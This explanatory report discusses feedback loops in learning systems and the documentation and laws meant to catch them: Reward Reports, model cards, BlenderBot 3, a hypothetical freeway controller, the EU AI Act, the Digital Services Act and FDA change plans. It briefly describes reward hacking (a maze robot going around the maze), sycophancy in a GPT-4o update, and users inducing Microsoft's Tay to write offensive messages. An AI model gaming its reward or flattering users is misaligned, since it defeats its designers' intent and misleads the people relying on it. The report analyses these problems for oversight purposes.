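Designers choose the planning horizon, which for a self-driving car might cover staying in a lane, crossing a junction or driving across a city. According to *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems*, these tasks place different burdens on the city even if the objective is always to minimise travel time. Routing across a city might require new signs, special lanes and tolls. The white paper calls the risk associated with the choice of horizon "inappropriate flow", meaning that information moves between people or institutions that would not normally share it. For example, a company that plans whole journeys needs to know where its passengers live and work, and it might use this information to set their fares.

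Defining the reward creates the risk of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. A robot rewarded for getting close to the far side of a maze might go around the maze instead of through it. Engineers may be able to find which term of the reward the system is exploiting by removing one term at a time and seeing how the behaviour changes. Even then, several workable rewards can remain, each reflecting a different idea of what the system is for.

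Designers also prune information by limiting what the system observes and which actions it can take. At a four-way stop, a car might measure only its distance from other vehicles and ignore pedestrians' eyes and drivers' hand signals. This makes learning easier but shifts some of the burden of avoiding accidents to everyone else. Andrew Ng, a board member of the self-driving company drive.ai, suggested asking people to be "lawful and considerate" instead of building software that can cope with someone on a pogo stick. The white paper uses the term "regulatory capture" for the risk that public agencies may end up redesigning roads to suit a company's sensors. The term usually means that a regulator serves the industry it oversees.

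Finally, designers may train several systems that act in the same environment. The risk is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people or systems adapt to it. The white paper gives the example of the 2016 blackout in South Australia. Extreme weather and lower output from wind farms reduced the state's supply, so the grid automatically drew more power from Victoria. This overloaded the connection between the states, which cut South Australia off and brought down its whole grid. Some companies in the energy market had not behaved as the designers assumed they would in an emergency.

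The blackout is only an analogy because it did not involve reinforcement learning. Pairing each choice with one risk also oversimplifies. In the freeway example, a company could cause reward hacking by leaving a type of vehicle out of the controller's observations. The list is more useful for prompting designers to examine each choice than for diagnosing what went wrong.

### What model cards and datasheets miss

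Two widely known documents record other parts of a system. A model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describes a trained model's recommended uses, its scores on the main measures and its known ethical problems. A datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed, describes a dataset's purpose, collection method, contents and recommended uses.

Gilbert and colleagues give three reasons why publishing a new model card after every update would not be enough. First, successive updates can undermine earlier attempts to reduce harm. Second, model cards do not record why the designers chose a learning method or what evidence would change their minds. Third, a model's interface can stay the same while the model changes, so an outside company may not know that it is using a different model.

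Suppose a lender publishes a model card every year, and the reported accuracy rises from 90 to 91 to 92 percent. Meanwhile, people in one district stop applying because the lender has refused so many of their neighbours. Every card is correct, but none mentions the missing applicants because each describes the model's performance only on the people still in the data. Accuracy may even have risen because the others stopped applying.

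The lender could add applications by district to its model cards and compare them each year. The format allows this but doesn't call for it. In Interconnects' *Three seasons of RL*, one of the researchers behind Reward Reports writes that it is hard for model cards to show how a system changes over time. He thinks he may never have seen one that includes the learning curve of a model trained with reinforcement learning.

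### The six parts of a Reward Report

A Reward Report is a document that records what a system optimises and what has changed since its release, and it is updated over the system's life. The template by Gilbert and colleagues has 26 headings in six parts. Their main example is a report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve using feedback from users. They wrote that report with help from Meta's team.

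| Part | What it records | Entry for BlenderBot 3 |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and how to contact them | Meta AI; training began in June 2022; no single contact for feedback |
| Optimisation intent | Goals, measures in the reward, measures watched separately, known failures | Several goals with no settled priority; users' votes on replies; the share of unsafe messages watched separately |
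| Institutional interface | Who is affected and how they can object | Users could vote a reply down and comment on it, but had no other direct way to contest it |
| Implementation | Details of the reward, data and algorithm | No retraining timetable, and no explanation of how users' votes would count against paid raters' labels |
| Evaluation | Tests, and how well they represent real use | Paid testers held conversations of 15 messages |
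| System maintenance | When to revisit the report, and what has changed | No update triggers and no updates by January 2023 |

Developers should keep some measures out of the reward because a system has no direct incentive to manipulate a measure that does not affect its score. OpenAI had no such measure for flattery when it reviewed the GPT-4o update.

According to the evaluation section, users gave a thumbs-up to about 4 percent of replies from the largest version of BlenderBot 3, and marked only about 1 percent as off-topic and another 1 percent as nonsensical or incorrect. This is another case of selective labels, because users may have voted only when a reply was unusually good or bad. The chatbot could therefore have been much less helpful than these figures suggest.

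Update triggers are events that require the operator to revisit the report before the next scheduled review. Examples include a safety metric crossing a set limit, or a named group using its right to demand an audit. Meta's team had not specified any triggers for BlenderBot 3. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that a public controversy might prompt an update, as with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users induced to write offensive messages in 2016. But a controversy is a poor trigger for a slow loop, which can do a lot of harm before anyone notices. A limit set in advance would be better, such as a rule that the operator must investigate if the chatbot's rate of agreement with false claims rises by 5 percentage points.

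A Reward Report differs from a model card mainly in its changelog, which records each change, the reason for it and what the operator learned. Gilbert and colleagues also want designers to write down how they expect the system to behave after a change and compare this with what happens, because any result is easy to explain after the fact. BlenderBot 3 had no updates to record, so we can't tell from its report how well this works.

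### How a changelog might expose a loop

The hypothetical freeway report has a fuller changelog.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | The designers wrote the first report, using simulations only |
| 1 January 2021 | The controller went live, and Caltrans and the two cities, Oakland and Berkeley, agreed to meet about every six weeks |
| 14 February | Performance was worse than predicted, so the designers extended the simulated road from 500 to 800 metres |
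| 1 April | Caltrans reported that the controller was holding back diesel vehicles, and began monitoring them separately |
| 15 May | Officials noted that far fewer diesel vehicles were using the exit |
| 12 June | Residents complained about diesel vehicles on nearby streets, and officials used the changelog to trace the cause |

The controller had made the exit less attractive to diesel vehicles, so their drivers went through residential areas. This is exogenous feedback, because the reward did not include what happened on those streets. The change looked like an improvement at first because it reduced diesel congestion at the exit. If the designers retrained the controller on the new traffic, it would have fewer diesel vehicles to learn from and might handle them even worse.

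The controller's planning horizon was too short to solve this problem. Its discount factor is 0.999 for each 0.2-second step, so a reward loses half its value in a little over two minutes. The complaints came more than five months after the controller went live, so someone had to look for effects far outside the period it optimised.

The changelog helped officials find the cause but did not prevent the harm. They had known about the problem with diesel vehicles for ten weeks but had not changed the controller, because accidents and drivers' complaints had not increased. An update trigger based on traffic in nearby streets might have alerted them earlier, but the designers would have had to think of those streets or ask someone who lived there.

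### Adoption and objections

Interest in Reward Reports has come mostly from researchers and teachers. *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* describes a 2022 workshop where participants wrote example reports, and Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* introduces them to students. On the project's website, Gilbert and colleagues advertised for interns to help develop the reports and acknowledged many open questions about how well the format would suit different applications. No company appears to have published a Reward Report and kept it up to date throughout a product's life.

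The published examples show that the questions can have informative answers, but not that a company would keep answering them or act on the answers. Gilbert and colleagues wrote about BlenderBot 3 only a few months after its release, and they reconstructed the history of MovieLens, the film recommendation site, from published accounts. The freeway deployment is imaginary. Their other example is MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind.

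The work involved is one reason a company might not keep its reports up to date. The freeway report requires three public agencies to meet about every six weeks. A company that updates a product every few days could not hold such a meeting each time, and staff might start copying old answers into new reports. The company could reduce the work by recording only what had changed and reserving full reviews for high-stakes systems. Keeping these records would also save some work later, because engineers need to know what changed when something goes wrong.

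Companies also have reasons to keep their rewards secret, since competitors could copy a published formula and people could exploit it. MovieLens can safely reveal that 90 percent of a film's ranking score comes from its predicted rating and 10 percent from its recent popularity, because few people would gain from manipulating the site. A large video platform that published its formula would help spammers manipulate its rankings. It could instead give the full report to an auditor or regulator and publish a summary, though residents and users would then have to trust that someone else had read the report properly.

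Legal liability gives companies another reason to write as little as possible. Gilbert and colleagues explain in their white paper that, under negligence rules, designers are at fault only if they acted irresponsibly about harm they could have foreseen and prevented. A candid list of expected failures could therefore become evidence against the company. Strict liability, which holds a producer responsible whether or not it was careless, would weaken this incentive.

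Self-reporting is the most serious problem. In their MovieLens report, Gilbert and colleagues state that changes in users and their preferences are more likely to have outside causes than to result from feedback, but they acknowledge that the site's data are not detailed enough to detect such feedback. Yet the ranking formula could create a loop, since recent popularity moves a film up the list, where more people see it and may rate it. Even researchers with nothing to hide can therefore dismiss a loop they have not measured, and a company whose profits depend on the answer has more reason to do so.

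Reports also contain ordinary mistakes. The freeway report says that one hour of simulation has 1,800 steps of 0.2 seconds, but the correct number is 18,000. An outside reader can catch this error with arithmetic, but would need access to the data to check a claim about users' behaviour.

### The EU's rule on feedback loops

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of this monitoring a legal duty. Article 15(4) requires providers of "high-risk" systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". Providers must also take measures to address any such feedback loops.

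The high-risk list includes systems that judge people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or help the police assess a person's risk of offending. It does not appear to include software that forecasts where crimes will happen but does not profile people. Article 15(4) may therefore not apply to such software, which is the subject of the best-known simulations of runaway feedback.

The Act also leaves unclear whether a model "continues to learn" if staff retrain it once a year. One of its recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, describes continued learning as a system automatically adapting how it works. A lender might therefore argue that each annual model is a new version and not a system that learns. This would be a weak reason to ignore the loop, because the selective labels are the same in both cases. Article 10 partly fills the gap by requiring providers to examine the training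 data of high-risk systems for possible bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs, whether or not the system keeps learning.

The Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects whether the system complies with the Act, or a change to the system's intended purpose. Changes to a learning system don't count if the provider described them in advance. For example, a lender that specified monthly retraining on the same kinds of data could retrain without a new assessment, but it might need one if it started using location data from applicants' phones.

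Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime. Where relevant, this includes interactions with other AI systems, so it could cover a hidden loop between two companies' products. But a provider may have little information about the other company's system.

User feedback could help with this monitoring, according to *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026). In a project with eBay, the researchers examined the feedback tools of 32 products and found common problems, such as unclear wording and forms that were hard to find. Better forms would help users report mistakes they notice, but would do less to reveal a change in users' own tastes, because someone whose tastes have changed may be satisfied. The provider would also need to keep some of this feedback out of training to have an independent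 check.

As of October 2026, none of the high-risk duties have taken effect, so there is no record of how regulators or courts interpret Article 15(4). Most were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

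### Preference shift and chatbots with fixed weights

Suppose a recommender gradually makes a user more interested in football. She clicks on more football videos, and the system learns from her clicks. The system's outputs have influenced its inputs, but the outputs are not obviously biased, because her clicks accurately record what she now wants and the recommendations match it. The Act does not define bias, so a court could interpret it broadly enough to include steering people's tastes. On a more natural reading, bias means systematic error or unfair treatment, and Article 15(4) would cover preference shift only if the recommender steered groups in unfairly different ways.

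The same difficulty arises when a bank's high interest rate causes the defaults the bank predicted, because the prediction is then accurate. Article 15(4) addresses loops that make a system's bias worse and is much less suited to loops like this one, which make the system's predictions come true.

Most recommenders are also outside the high-risk list. In 2023, the European Parliament proposed adding the recommenders of the largest social media platforms, but the final Act left them out. The Act separately bans manipulative techniques in any AI system, including a recommender or chatbot, if the techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A slow change in users' tastes would rarely meet that standard.

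A general chatbot with fixed weights would usually fall outside Article 15(4) because it is not high-risk unless its provider intends it for a listed use, such as screening job applicants, and because it does not continue to learn in the usual sense. The second reason is weaker if the chatbot saves notes about its users. The Act regulates whole systems, not only model weights, so someone could argue that a chatbot with a memory adapts after release. A chatbot without a memory could still be part of a feedback loop through a user's life. For example, its advice could worsen a quarrel that the user then describes in her next conversation.

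If a chatbot with fixed weights counts as high-risk, its provider must still monitor it and make it as resilient as possible to errors that arise from its interaction with people. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models includes harmful manipulation among those risks. These duties apply even if the model isn't retrained, but they focus on large-scale harm and may not cover a feedback loop that affects one user at a time.

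A Reward Report fits this case better. Gilbert and colleagues note that a chatbot may be "technically static" even though nobody can specify its effects on society in advance. They therefore want its operator to revisit the report as those effects appear, even if the weights haven't changed.

### Rules for platforms and medical software

The EU's Digital Services Act applies more directly to preference shift. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks that come from the design or use of their services, including risks to elections, public health, children and people's mental well-being. They must do this at least once a year, and before introducing features likely to have a critical effect on these risks. They must also consider how their recommenders contribute, take steps to reduce the risks and pay for an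 independent audit every year.

The assessment could cover a feed that makes users more hostile, or one that rewards creators for writing angrier posts, even if its outputs aren't biased and its model doesn't keep learning. It would not cover every change in taste, since a growing interest in football, for example, is not a systemic risk. It also leaves out smaller platforms, and it applies to a chatbot only if the chatbot counts as a very large platform or search engine, or is part of one.

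The platforms write the assessments themselves, and the law does not prescribe a measure of the strength of platforms' influence on people. Performative power could be used as one, at least for clicks and other outcomes that investigators can record. The Act also lets approved researchers request data from platforms, which could help them follow users and creators for longer than most experiments do.

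Large platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. This option gives people more control over future recommendations, but the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues suggests that it may not undo the effects of earlier recommendations.

In the United States, a company that makes a significant change to approved medical software must normally get new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since a 2022 change in the law, the company can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

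A company might sell software that flags possible strokes on brain scans and plan to retrain it every three months on scans from new hospitals. If doctors look closely only at the scans it flags, the strokes it misses may enter the training data labeled as healthy brains, and the next version will learn to miss them too. Before it has a new version to sell, the company could commit in its plan to having specialists check a random sample of unflagged scans and to blocking any update that misses more strokes than the original.

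Such plans are less suited to loops that change doctors or patients. Doctors might become worse at reading scans because they rely on the software, or a prediction that a patient will die might be self-fulfilling. A test of the software alone would not reveal either problem.

| Instrument | Loops it can reach | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards and datasheets | Gaps in training data, if someone compares successive editions | People and effects outside the data |
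| Reward Reports | Any loop the operator thinks to monitor, including preference shift and loops with fixed weights | Voluntary and self-reported |
| AI Act, Article 15(4) | Biased outputs that return as inputs to high-risk systems that keep learning | Preference shift, self-confirming predictions and most chatbots |
| AI Act, monitoring duty | Other changes in how high-risk systems perform, including through other AI systems | Most recommenders and general chatbots |
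| Digital Services Act | Changes in users and creators that create a systemic risk | Smaller platforms, lenders and police forces |
| FDA change plans | Retraining on medical data that the software has distorted | Changes in doctors and patients that don't reduce measured accuracy |

Both the AI Act and the FDA's approach let a company plan changes in advance, so the baseline against which the plan measures those changes is important. Suppose a lender's plan allows monthly retraining as long as the approval rate in each district falls by no more than 5 percent from the month before. If a feedback loop lowers one district's rate by the full 5 percent every month, the lender will always comply, but the rate will fall by 46 percent in a year (1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46). A second limit, of 10 percent below the original rate, would stop the third update. The plan would also have to count applications,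 because a district where people have stopped applying can have few loans and a steady approval rate.
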